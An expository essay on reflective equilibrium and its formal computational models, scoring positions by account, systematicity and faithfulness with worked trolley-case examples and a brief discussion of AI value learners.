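# Computational models of reflective equilibrium as a procedure for constructing values

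## Reflective equilibrium and the idea of constructing values

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to think about a subject, most often a moral one, by adjusting particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. The name also refers to the state in which the adjusting ends. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and says that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it. Someone who proposes a principle, tries it on examples, and then either amends the principle or accepts an unwelcome verdict is probably practising it. For most of the method's history, its supporters and critics described it only in prose. Since 2021, several philosophers have written it as an algorithm and run it on computers to measure how far the result depends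 on the starting judgments, on chance and on the order of the cases.

For example, suppose Anna holds four views about lying. She thinks it is wrong to lie to a buyer about a car's brakes, and wrong for a doctor to tell a dying patient that she will recover, even to comfort her. She thinks it is right to lie to a man with a knife about where your friend is hiding, and fine to tell a friend that his dull wedding speech was good. Anna first tries the principle that lying is always wrong, which conflicts with her views on the knife and the speech. She is unwilling to give up her view on the knife, so she amends the principle to say that lying is wrong unless it prevents serious physical harm. Under this principle, praising the speech is still wrong, so she drops her view that it was fine, which she never held very firmly. Her principle and her remaining judgments now agree, and the principle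 also covers cases she has never thought about.

She could instead have adopted the principle that a lie is wrong only when it leaves an innocent person worse off. This fits her judgments about the brakes, the knife and the speech, but she would have to give up her judgment about the dying patient. The result is also an equilibrium, and like the first it uses one principle and abandons one judgment, but it contradicts the first about both the speech and the dying patient.

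### Goodman's circle and Rawls's judges

Nelson Goodman described the procedure before it had a name, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that concerns logic and prediction, not ethics. He observed that we justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of deduction. He argued that the rules are justified in turn by accepted practice, and rejected two traditional answers, that they follow from a self-evident axiom and that they rest on the nature of the human mind. If a rule yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, we amend the rule; if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend, we reject the inference. Goodman admitted that this looks flagrantly circular but called the circle virtuous: "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either."

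Goodman held that the same goes for predictions and the rules of induction, and he compared the process to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to fit what people call trees, and then it guides them in doubtful cases. Sometimes, though, we let a definition overrule usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that leaves out whales. Anna's treatment of the wedding speech is a similar case in morality, where a principle overrules a judgment.

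In ethics, this approach begins with John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and he first specified whose judgments should count. His "competent moral judges" have normal intelligence, know the ordinary facts of the world, reason with an open mind and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He did not define them by the principles they hold, because he wanted to use their agreement as a reason to accept principles. He kept only their "considered" judgments. To make one, a judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the judgment, must have looked into the facts of a real conflict, and must feel certain. The judgment must not come from consciously applying a principle, because judgments produced by a principle cannot fairly test it. It must also be stable,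 meaning that other competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.

The task was then to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdict in each. He did not expect to automate the search, writing that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery."

Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls named reflective equilibrium and made revision in both directions central to it. He now describes considered judgments as those of a person with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. Even the firmest of them, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, are only "provisional fixed points", a phrase that Knight takes up. Rawls no longer requires competent judges to agree. That requirement, the stability test of 1951, would have removed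 much of the variation between people's starting points before the adjusting began. In the version that became standard, each person begins from her own judgments, which may differ from other people's.

### What goes in, and how widely one looks

Philosophers still disagree about which judgments reflective equilibrium should start from. Rawls would discard judgments that a person makes with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that a weakly held judgment may well be rejected during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. Knight adds the case of someone with far-right convictions who is also weakly drawn to equality and liberty. A confidence test would exclude the judgments that might have corrected him. David Lewis excluded nothing. He regarded intuitions and philosophical theories alike as opinions, some firmer than others, which we should bring into balance.

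Judgments also don't have to be about particular cases. By 1974 Rawls was saying that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, so "cruelty is wrong" can be a judgment just as "what he did to that dog was wrong" can. A judgment then differs from a principle in the role it plays. Baumberger and Brun's *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* makes this explicit with two terms that the formal models also use. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts about the subject, and her *theory* is the set of principles with which she tries to systematise them. A sentence can be both a commitment and part of the theory, as Anna's amended principle is if she comes to believe it.

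The method has a narrow and a wide version, which differ in how much else Anna has to consider. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match the judgments she already has, and corrects a few irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she considers a broad range of rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her beliefs on related matters, such as psychology or the nature of persons. Rawls drew the contrast and preferred the wide version, but doubted that anyone could complete it. Norman Daniels developed it in 1979, and Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, credit him with promoting the idea that one should examine a moral theory in light of background theories as well as commitments.

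Background theories are supposed to give support that the moral judgments do not already supply, but Daniels saw that they might not. Suppose someone defends the principle that nobody should be very badly off by appealing to a theory of free will on which nobody is responsible for their choices, but believes that theory only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. Her argument is circular, so the theory adds no support. Daniels therefore required that background theories rest at least partly on grounds other than those judgments. Michael DePaul called the requirement superfluous, arguing that anyone who deliberately invented her background beliefs in this way would not be following the method. Knight suggests that deliberate circularity may not be the main worry, since a principle can also fit a person's moral judgments by accident, much as a scientific generalisation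 can match the observations without being a law. Testing the principle against independently supported background theories can expose such an accident. DePaul thought that testing it on enough cases might do so too.

The standard also requires more than fit, because a person could reach perfect agreement by discarding every judgment that caused trouble. For this reason, Catherine Elgin, whose account Baumberger and Brun develop, gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour. They tie the result to something other than its own coherence. Baumberger and Brun describe equilibrium as a stable balance between a conservative pull from a person's initial commitments and a progressive pull from goals such as simplicity and scope. DePaul wanted no presumption in favour of initial commitments. He argued that reflection may end in something like a conversion and that the method should allow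 for that.

### Evidence of values, or their source

On one reading, the views Anna ends up with are evidence about moral facts that hold whatever she thinks, because a well-examined, coherent set of views is a reasonable guide to those facts, much as a well-tested theory is a guide to nature. Knight names David Brink as a defender of this reading and Daniels as a more tentative one.

On the constructivist reading, a value is correct *because* it comes out of the procedure, and there are no independent facts for the procedure to get right or wrong. Some of the founding texts lean this way. Goodman held that justifying induction is no more than describing or defining valid induction. Rawls wrote in 1951 that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist. But the full constructivist thesis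 is stronger than anything Rawls defended. His own construction took place in the "original position", an imagined agreement among people who do not know their place in society, and he used reflective equilibrium to check whether he had described that agreement well. He claimed objectivity for the outcome only for limited political purposes.

The two readings diverge when different starting points lead to different results. Anna can reach two equilibria, and they conflict about the deathbed lie. If there is an independent fact about deathbed lies, at least one of her equilibria is mistaken. Her starting judgments were then something like poor data, and the conflict is a sign that her method is less reliable than she hoped. On the constructivist reading, neither equilibrium is mistaken, because each came out of the procedure and the procedure is the only standard. Whatever led her to one equilibrium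 rather than the other, such as a mood or the case she happened to think of first, then determines what is right.

The two views differ less in practice than this contrast suggests. A believer in moral facts cannot look them up either, so she also corrects her views by further reflection. Both camps can follow Thomas Scanlon's advice to go back to the point where two lines of reflection parted and ask which decision still looks better. Anna, for example, might realise that she gave up the judgment about the patient only because she was tired. For the constructivist, however, this second look is another pass through the same procedure, with its own starting points.

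Constructivists can respond by accepting several equally good answers. Knight, following Scanlon, argues that judging two equilibria equally justified is no less objective than ranking one above the other. That position is respectable, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether to tell the patient. Constructivists can also tighten the entry conditions so that fewer starting points qualify. But the method's defenders mostly refuse to screen judgments for truth or justification in advance, because they think that what counts as justified should emerge at the end, after every relevant theory has been considered. On this reading, it matters a good deal how often different starting points lead to different equilibria, because constructivists can accept the exceptions if they are rare.

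### What a value learner would have to do

The same question arises for a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what to aim for from human judgments, choices or statements instead of receiving a finished goal from its designers. Its evidence will be incomplete and inconsistent. People approve of honesty in general but also of particular lies, choose differently at different times, disagree with one another, and have never considered most of the situations the system will meet. In the *synthesis step*, the system has to turn this evidence into one usable set of values. It must resolve the conflicts, give answers in cases that nobody has judged, and stay close enough to the evidence that the resulting values are still those of the people who supplied it.

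On paper, this is close to a description of reflective equilibrium, which is why the method looks like a candidate. But a value learner would revise other people's judgments for them, whereas Anna revises her own, and a principle she doesn't accept has no influence on the outcome. Knight notes a similar problem with proposals that philosophers take the public's verdicts on cases as their input, because the people who hold the judgments are then no longer the ones who adjust them.

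If there are moral facts, a value learner that starts from evidence that happens to be misleading ends up with wrong values, and someone might hope to discover the error. If reflective equilibrium itself makes its results correct, then the designers who choose the procedure and the sample of judgments have partly chosen the values, and they cannot use the system's output to check those choices.

### Why anyone built formal models

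Critics began attacking the method soon after Rawls named it. Peter Singer called it subjectivist, Richard Brandt complained that it only reshuffles a person's prejudices, and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later argued that it is not enough to justify views that aim at truth. Defenders responded, but the dispute was never settled. Brun and colleagues attribute this to the vague descriptions of the method that both sides relied on. They also report Beisbart and Brun's worry that a defender can adjust the method one way to escape one objection and another way to escape the next, so that it is unclear whether any single version withstands them all.

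In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) point out that even the most careful earlier accounts gave no rules for choosing principles and described the end state with metaphors such as "coherence" and "equilibrium" itself. For example, whether the method is too conservative depends on how much weight a person gives to keeping her original judgments when adopting a simpler theory would mean dropping some. The older accounts mostly did not specify this weight, and the charge of conservatism is neither true nor false until someone does.

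Once someone has fixed the rules for adjusting judgments and principles, they can calculate whether the adjusting always stops, whether it stops at the best available position, and how often different starting points lead to the same result. Rawls raised the possibility that our initial judgments, or the course of reflection itself, affect where we end up, but he set the question aside. A programmer can answer it for a particular set of rules by running them on a few thousand artificial starting points. A working model also refutes the old suspicion that the method is a jumble of attractive ideas that nobody could spell out consistently.

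No simulation can establish that the rules are the right ones. Beisbart and colleagues leave the weights open, and consider whether the method dictates them, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. They also leave open whether a view is justified only by the state it is in or partly by the steps taken to reach it. If only the state matters, anyone who finds better steps should switch to them. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards this answer, but their argument for it is philosophical, and their program would run the same either way.

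There are a few kinds of models. In the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, an agent considers every sentence on a topic at once and revises theory and commitments in turn. In Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter's model, agents meet one case at a time and judge it against a rule. Other researchers represent beliefs as a network and look for the most coherent pattern of acceptance. Some, like Finnur Dellsén, describe the equilibrium state in terms of probabilities.

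## How a moral position is represented and scored

A computational model of reflective equilibrium first has to define what a moral position consists of and what makes one position better than another. Beisbart and colleagues define both before they describe how a person moves from one position to the next. Their model gives every possible position on a topic a score, and a separate routine then searches for positions with higher scores. Because the routine only moves towards higher scores, a fault in the scoring will affect the results however well the routine works.

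### Sentences, arguments and closure

The model treats a topic as a finite list of sentences, the *sentence pool*. The pool includes the negation of every sentence in it, and it stays fixed, so nobody can think of a new principle halfway through. Here is a small pool based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's writing on trolley cases, in which someone can save several people only at another person's expense:

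- s1: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- s2: A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a heavy man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

With their negations, these make eight sentences in four pairs. The model also needs a list of deductively valid arguments whose premises and conclusions all come from the pool. Beisbart and colleagues take these arguments to be valid without specifying what makes them valid. This pool has three: s4 implies s1, s4 implies s3, and s4 implies not-s2, because the bystander at the switch saves the five by killing the one.

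The model distinguishes two grades of consistency. A set of sentences is *minimally consistent* if it does not contain both a sentence and its negation. The set {s2, s4} is minimally consistent, even though s4 rules out s2 given the arguments. Full consistency takes the arguments into account. A set is complete if it contains each sentence in the pool or that sentence's negation. A complete set is fully consistent if it is minimally consistent and contains the conclusion of every argument whose premises it contains. An incomplete set is fully consistent if it can be extended to a complete set that is fully consistent. The set {s2, s4} cannot be extended in this way, so it is not fully consistent.

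The *closure* of a consistent set contains every sentence that appears in all of the set's fully consistent completions. The closure of {s4} is therefore {s1, not-s2, s3, s4}. Arguments also apply in reverse. For example, someone who accepts s1, s2 and s3 has to reject s4, because s4 would rule out s2, so the closure of {s1, s2, s3} includes not-s4. The closure contains only sentences from the pool, which excludes conjunctions such as "s1 and s3".

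A person's position consists of her commitments and her theory. Her commitments can be any minimally consistent set of sentences, so she may have no view on some sentences and may contradict herself without noticing. Her theory must be fully consistent, but any sentence in the pool can be one of its principles, even a verdict on a single case. Beisbart and colleagues allowed principles that are not law-like because they wanted to use the score to find out which sentences make good principles. Even four pairs of sentences allow 81 sets of commitments and 62 theories, including the empty set in each case, which gives 5,022 possible positions.

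### Account, faithfulness and systematicity

Three scores between 0 and 1 measure how good a position is. Two of them, account and faithfulness, use a weighted Hamming distance, which compares two sets entry by entry and adds up penalties for the differences. Account measures how closely a person's current commitments match the closure of her theory, and faithfulness measures how much of her initial commitments the current ones preserve.

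| For a given sentence | Penalty in account | Penalty in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The sets agree, or neither takes a side | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second set takes a side | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first set takes a side | 1 | 1 |
| The sets take opposite sides | 1 | 1 |

Write C for the commitments, C₀ for the initial commitments, T for the theory, D for the total penalty and N for the number of sentence pairs. The formulas are then:

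Account: A(C, T) = G( D(C, closure of T) / N )

Faithfulness: F(C given C₀) = G( D(C₀, C) / N )

Systematicity: S(T) = G( (number of principles in T − 1) / (number of sentences in the closure of T) )

where G(x) = 1 − x²

The penalty of 0.3 applies when the theory implies something that the person has not accepted. Beisbart and colleagues count this against her for two reasons. Goodman spoke of agreement between rules and judgments, and a theory with many consequences she hasn't accepted doesn't fully agree with her judgments. The penalty also gives her an incentive to accept what follows from her theory. These reasons support having some penalty, but not 0.3 in particular. Faithfulness has no such penalty, because a person who forms new views can still keep all her old ones.

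In the table, a theory loses as much for being silent about a commitment as for contradicting it. A person loses as much faithfulness by suspending judgment on something she used to believe as by coming to believe the opposite. Both points will matter in the trolley example.

Systematicity depends only on the theory. It falls as principles are added and rises with the size of the closure, and an empty theory gets 0 by stipulation. Joining three principles with "and" could raise the score, because the result would count as one principle. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the pool need not contain such conjunctions.

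### From three scores to one

The three goals often conflict, because a theory with fewer principles usually fits fewer judgments. The *achievement function* combines them into a weighted sum:

Z = a × A + s × S + f × F

The weights a, s and f cannot be negative and add up to 1. A position's score depends on C₀, so the same theory and commitments can be the best available position for one person and a poor one for someone with different initial commitments. A *global optimum* is a position that no other position outscores, given the initial commitments and the weights. There may be several, and there is always at least one because the pool is finite.

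A global optimum need not be an equilibrium. Suppose someone starts with s1, s2 and s3 and gives account a weight of 0.2, systematicity 0.5 and faithfulness 0.3. Her highest-scoring position, at 0.988, has s4 as its theory and all four sentences as commitments, so she accepts a principle along with a judgment that contradicts it. Reversing her judgment about the bystander at the switch would lower the score to 0.981, because she cares more about keeping her old views than about fitting them to her theory.

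For this reason, Beisbart and colleagues add further conditions. A global optimum is a reflective equilibrium state, the weaker notion, if its theory and commitments are consistent with each other. It is a *full equilibrium state*, the stricter notion, if the commitments are exactly what the theory implies, in which case account is 1.

### The bystander at the switch

Suppose Anna, from the earlier example about lying, starts with s1, s2 and s3. She thinks that the judge and the bystander on the bridge must not kill and that the bystander at the switch may. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The scores below are hand calculations from the formulas, not figures that Beisbart and colleagues report.

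| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | s1, s2, s3 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| s4 | s1, not-s2, s3, s4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| s4 | s1, s3, s4 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| s4 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3, not-s4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
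| s2 | s2, not-s4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |

Anna first needs a theory for her current commitments. If she picks s4, she incurs a penalty of 1 because it contradicts her commitment about the switch, and another 0.3 because it implies s4 itself, which she has not yet accepted. The total of 1.3, divided by four, is 0.325. Subtracting the square of that, about 0.106, from 1 gives an account score of 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so the position scores 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10, or about 0.942.

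Her other obvious choice is to use her three judgments as the theory. Account is then almost perfect, losing only the small penalty for not-s4. But three principles with a closure of four sentences have a systematicity of 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75, and the total falls to 0.909. The single principle s4 scores higher than this list even though it gets one of her three judgments wrong, and no other theory does better than s4 for these commitments.

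With s4 as her theory, Anna scores highest if she accepts everything it implies. She adds s4 to her commitments and concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. Account rises to 1. Faithfulness drops to 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.938, but its weight is 0.10, so the drop lowers her score by less than 0.01. The new position scores 0.994.

It is also the global optimum. A second principle would lose at least 0.02 in weighted systematicity, so the best theory must have only one. No single principle in the pool implies all three of her starting judgments, so she has to give up a judgment or keep one that her theory doesn't account for. Giving up one judgment lowers the score by 0.006, while keeping one unaccounted for lowers it by 0.034. Only s4 limits the total loss to 0.006. Since her commitments now match the closure of s4 exactly, she has reached a full equilibrium state.

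If Anna kept s4 as her theory and suspended judgment about the switch, she would lose as much faithfulness as if she reversed her judgment. She would also lose a little account, because her theory would still imply something she doesn't accept. The model therefore takes her from thinking that the bystander may act to thinking that he may not. Thomson reached the same verdict in 2008 on moral grounds, whereas Anna reaches it because her new theory has one principle instead of three.

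Among positions whose theory accounts for every commitment, one can beat the reversal only if the weight of faithfulness (f) is more than four times the weight of systematicity (s). Such a position needs a faithfulness score above 0.938, so it must keep all three of Anna's starting judgments. Apart from s4, no other sentence in the pool implies s1 or s3, and s4 is incompatible with s2, so the theory must contain all three judgments as principles. Its systematicity is then at most 0.75. Compared with the reversal, the position gains 0.0625 × f and loses at least 0.25 × s. If the weight of account stays at 0.55, f must be above 0.36 and s below 0.09.

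The restriction to theories that account for everything matters because, if Anna gives account very little weight, she can keep her judgment about the switch with a smaller loss in score by leaving some of her commitments outside the theory or by contradicting it. Neither kind of position is what people hoped to get from the method.

### Why the penalties are squared

Because G squares its input, the first mismatch lowers account only slightly, and each further one lowers it by more. With four sentences, one full penalty lowers account from 1 to about 0.94, a second lowers it to 0.75 and a third to about 0.44. Beisbart and colleagues intend this, because they think a small departure from a perfect fit should make almost no difference and a further failure should count for more when the fit is already bad.

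The effect can change which theory a person chooses. In one of the model's published examples, which has seven sentence pairs, an agent starts with five commitments. A strong principle implies three of them, contradicts the fourth and leaves the fifth undecided. At first, leaving out the fifth would lower weighted account by 0.030, while adding it as a second principle lowers weighted systematicity by only 0.011, so the agent adds it. The agent then adjusts the commitments to fit this theory perfectly. Now the same omission would lower weighted account by only 0.007, which is less than 0.011, so the agent drops the second principle. (These figures are again hand calculations, using the example's weights of 0.35 for account and 0.55 for systematicity.) Without squaring, the omission would have lowered account by the same amount both times.

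In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examined how much depends on this choice by testing variants that replace G with the linear function 1 − x. They found that the behaviour of these variants changes abruptly where account and faithfulness have equal weight, and they explain why in an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*. Every global optimum is a full equilibrium state if account weighs more, but keeps all the initial commitments, including any contradictions, if faithfulness weighs more.

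The proof goes sentence by sentence. When a commitment conflicts with the theory, revising it to match removes a penalty from account and adds at most an equally large one to faithfulness. Each sentence contributes separately to a linear sum, so the larger weight determines the outcome in every case. A person who weights account at 0.41 and faithfulness at 0.39 will revise whatever her theory requires, but if she swaps the two weights, she will keep all her commitments. It is hard to believe that such a small difference should matter so much.

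Squaring prevents the jump because the penalty for one mismatch then depends on how many others there are. The share of global optima that are full equilibrium states therefore changes gradually as the weights shift. This seems to me the best argument for squaring, although it supports using some curve rather than this one in particular. The shape of the curve also affects individual verdicts. With linear measures, Anna could keep her judgment about the switch in a fully accounted position once faithfulness had more than twice the weight of systematicity, instead of four times.

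### What the model leaves out

Anna may be far surer about the switch than about the judge, but the model gives every commitment the same weight. Goodman's procedure depends on such differences in firmness, so the omission is serious. Beisbart and colleagues agree that a realistic application would need varying weights. They say these would be straightforward to build into account and faithfulness, and that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities.

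The model also lacks background theories, at least on the surface, which makes it a model of narrow reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues suggest reading these theories into the arguments, so that an argument counts as valid if its conclusion follows from its premises together with the background theories. The trolley pool already does this, since the step from s4 to not-s2 assumes that diverting a trolley towards a man is a way of killing him. Alternatively, a modeller can add a fixed background theory to the pool and forbid the other parts of the position to contradict it.

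Suppose Anna rejects that assumption and we delete the argument. Nothing in the pool now conflicts with her judgment about the switch, but she still ends up with no view about it. Her best position has s4 as its theory and s1, s3 and s4 as commitments, again with a score of 0.994. Keeping the judgment would lower the score to 0.966 if she left it outside the theory and to 0.978 if she made it a second principle. This happens because the score penalizes silence and contradiction equally. Beisbart and colleagues observe that initial commitments with few connections to the others typically drop out, and they find this plausible. It is less plausible for a judgment that someone holds firmly and has no reason to doubt. Both of their devices also keep the background theories fixed, so Anna's moral judgments can never lead her to revise them.

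A third simplification is that a theory in the model accounts for a judgment only by entailing it, whereas a principle can also support a judgment by making it likely, as a statistical explanation does. Beisbart and colleagues propose to admit inductive arguments and to reinterpret consistency as a kind of coherence, but they leave the details for later. One difficulty is that a sentence either belongs to the closure or doesn't, so a principle that made a verdict slightly more likely than not would count as much as one that guaranteed it. Entailment may also be too weak a requirement, because a contrived principle can entail a judgment without explaining it. Beisbart and colleagues respond by restricting which sentences and arguments enter the model. They add that on some accounts of explanation, explanatory hypotheses are the ones with many consequences, which the model does take into account.

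Finally, the model does not represent a principle's internal structure. "Lying is always wrong" counts as one principle, and so does "lying is wrong unless it prevents serious physical harm" or a principle with nine exceptions. Beisbart and colleagues reply that whoever sets up the pool can leave out complicated principles.

That reply gives whoever writes the pool a lot of power. Suppose the trolley pool had a fifth sentence: "You may kill one person to save five if you do so by diverting an existing threat, and otherwise you may not." This sentence implies s1, s2 and s3. If Anna adopts it as her only principle and accepts its consequences, she keeps all her starting judgments, including the one about the switch, and scores a perfect 1 whatever the weights. The formulas don't determine whether the new principle is too complicated to admit. It contains an exception, but so do many respectable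 moral principles. In this example, the decision to admit or exclude the principle, made before any scoring begins, settles what Anna will think about the bystander.

### A principle that implies nothing

In the last row of the first trolley table, Anna drops her judgments about the judge and the bridge, makes "the bystander may divert the trolley" her entire theory, and accepts only that sentence and the rejection of s4. Strangely, this position scores 0.975, while keeping all three judgments and using them as her theory scores only 0.913.

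This happens because the formula for systematicity subtracts 1 from the number of principles, so a theory with one principle always gets the maximum score, however little follows from it. In a chapter on *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 73 per cent of global optima in their simulations of the original model had maximal systematicity and therefore a single principle. Only 11.5 per cent had maximal account, and the same share had maximal faithfulness. They suspect that the formula is partly responsible. But they rarely found positions with only one principle and one commitment, so the most extreme form of the problem seems uncommon. Anna's near-empty position doesn't win either, since it scores about 0.02 less than the reversal.

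The near-empty position can win once we try to repair another part of the model by adding strength of conviction. Suppose Anna's judgment about the switch is her firmest, and losing it carries a penalty of 2.5 instead of 1. The score of the reversal then falls to 0.961, and the near-empty position, which still scores 0.975, becomes the global optimum. It keeps her firmest judgment and drops the other two, although one would expect her to return to a position that respects all three. Adding strength of conviction may be straightforward, as Beisbart and colleagues say, but it won't give sensible results in this case unless someone also changes the measure of systematicity.

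In another appendix, *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, Freivogel and Cacean say that a better measure of systematicity should rise with a theory's content and fall with its number of principles. A theory that implies something beyond its own principles should rank above any theory that doesn't, and adding an unconnected principle to it should lower its score. They also want the measure to reward principles that have to be combined to yield their consequences, and principles that would imply more given further assumptions.

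The original measure correctly handles the number of principles and unconnected additions. However, it ignores content when a theory has only one principle, and it can rank idle theories too high. For example, three principles that imply nothing further score 0.56, while six principles that together imply a seventh sentence score 0.49. The measure also cannot detect whether principles work together, because it uses only the sizes of the theory and its closure.

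The smallest repair subtracts a number below 1 from the number of principles, so that even a single principle gains from having more consequences. In a pool of seven sentence pairs, subtracting 0.1 is enough to put the idle theories at the bottom as well. Another proposal counts only the consequences that are not themselves principles:

S(T) = (number of sentences in the closure of T − number of principles in T) / (N − 1)

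On this measure s4 still scores 1, while the theory consisting of s2 alone scores a third. With her original weights and equal penalties, Anna's near-empty position falls from 0.975 to 0.742, below the 0.767 of the position that keeps her three judgments. But this measure also has a fault. If she adds s1 to the theory {s2}, the theory gains one principle and its closure gains one sentence, yet the score does not change. Dividing the score by the square root of the number of principles corrects this.

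The most elaborate proposal measures content by how many complete, consistent positions a theory rules out, which captures consequences that depend on further assumptions. It meets every requirement except the one about principles working together. In Freivogel and Cacean's test case, a theory whose two principles had to be combined scored 0.32 and one whose principles worked separately scored 0.40, although they wanted the first to score higher.

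They do not yet recommend replacing the original measure. They have not run the model with any of the alternatives, and they present the requirements as intuitions, without defending them systematically. Some of the requirements may also conflict, in which case it might be better to score them separately and give each its own weight. A better measure would not necessarily favour Anna's starting judgments more. If systematicity counts only the consequences that are not principles, the gap between s4 and her list of three judgments grows from 0.25 to 0.67. Faithfulness would then need almost eleven times the weight of systematicity, instead of four times, before a theory that accounted for all her commitments could permit the bystander to divert the trolley.

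## The adjustment loop and where it stops

With the achievement function, Anna can tell which of two positions is better, but she still needs a way to get from her present position to a better one. Beisbart and colleagues provide one, a loop that revises theory and commitments in turn:

1. Start with the initial commitments and any theory at all.
2. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest total score with them. If several theories tie, keep the current one if it is among them, and otherwise pick one of them at random.
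3. Hold this theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest total score with it. Treat ties in the same way.
4. Stop if steps 2 and 3 changed nothing. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In step 2, Anna only weighs account against systematicity, because faithfulness doesn't depend on the theory. In step 3, she weighs account against faithfulness. Faithfulness is always measured against her initial commitments, not those of the previous round, so several small changes reduce it as much as one large change with the same result.

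### Why the loop has to end

The score can never fall, because in each revision Anna's options include what she already has. Under the rule about ties, she changes her theory or her commitments only if the new position scores strictly higher. She can therefore never return to a position she has left, since that would lower the score. The number of positions is finite, so she eventually stops changing. The position where she stops is a *fixed point*, which further revision leaves unchanged.

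The proof would fail without the tie rule, since Anna could switch forever between two equally good theories. The proof also gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. It only shows that she visits no position twice, and even her four trolley sentences allow 5,022 positions. But in practice the loop is short. Freivogel and Cacean found in *General Ensemble Properties*, a chapter of their 2024 report, that the original model often revises the commitments only once before it stops.

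### Case C, step by step

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the loop with four cases that use the same seven sentences, which have no particular meaning. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. Accepting both s1 and s2 is inconsistent because they have contradictory implications for s4 and s6. Case C is the example mentioned above, in which the agent adopts a second principle and soon drops it. The agent starts with commitments to s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent, but none implies another. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The steps below come from the paper, and the scores are hand calculations from its formulas.

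| Step | Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2. New commitments | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3. New theory | s2 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4. New commitments | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

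In step 1, the agent could use its five commitments as its theory, but so many principles would lower the total to 0.818. The principle s2 alone implies three of the five, and adding s3 covers a fourth. The pair s1 and s7 scores the same. The agent picks between the two pairs at random, and its pick determines which of two equally good positions it ends in.

In step 2, the agent accepts everything its theory implies, so it reverses its view of s4. Keeping that view would have made weighted faithfulness 0.002 higher but weighted account 0.007 lower.

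In step 3, the agent drops s3 from the theory because, as explained above, squaring keeps the penalty for a single omission small once everything else fits. Leaving s3 out in step 1 would have raised the penalty in account from 1.6 to 2.6, whereas now it raises the penalty only from 0 to 1.

In step 4, the agent gives up s3 as a commitment too, because its theory no longer implies it. The decision is close, since account gains 0.007 and faithfulness loses 0.006. Because s3 is the second starting commitment the agent gives up, losing it lowers faithfulness three times as much as losing the first did. The agent therefore drops s3 only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness, and here it has three and a half times. The agent loses s3 because no theory with a single principle covers both s3 and most of the other commitments, not because anything in the pool conflicts with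 it.

Two more revisions change nothing, so the loop stops.

### Stopping short of the best position

The final position in case C is also a global optimum, but not every fixed point is. The loop changes only one half of a position at a time, so it can stop at a position that could be improved only by changing both halves together.

This can happen to Anna. Suppose she starts with the same trolley judgments as before, that the judge and the bystander on the bridge must not kill and that the bystander at the switch may. But she now gives account a weight of 0.70, systematicity 0.20 and faithfulness 0.10. With account weighted so heavily, using her three judgments as her theory scores 0.946, against 0.926 for s4, the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. She therefore adopts the three judgments as her theory, accepts their one further consequence, that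 s4 is false, and reaches a score of 0.950. She can't get any further. With her present commitments, s4 would score only 0.825, and with her present theory, no other commitments would do as well. Yet if she adopted s4 and all its consequences at once, she would score 0.994.

Account causes the difficulty because it is the only score that depends on both the theory and the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every fixed point is a global optimum if account has no weight, since a person can then choose the best theory and the best commitments separately. They prove the same for when account has all the weight, because a person then picks the theory that fits best and accepts exactly what it implies, which gives her a perfect score.

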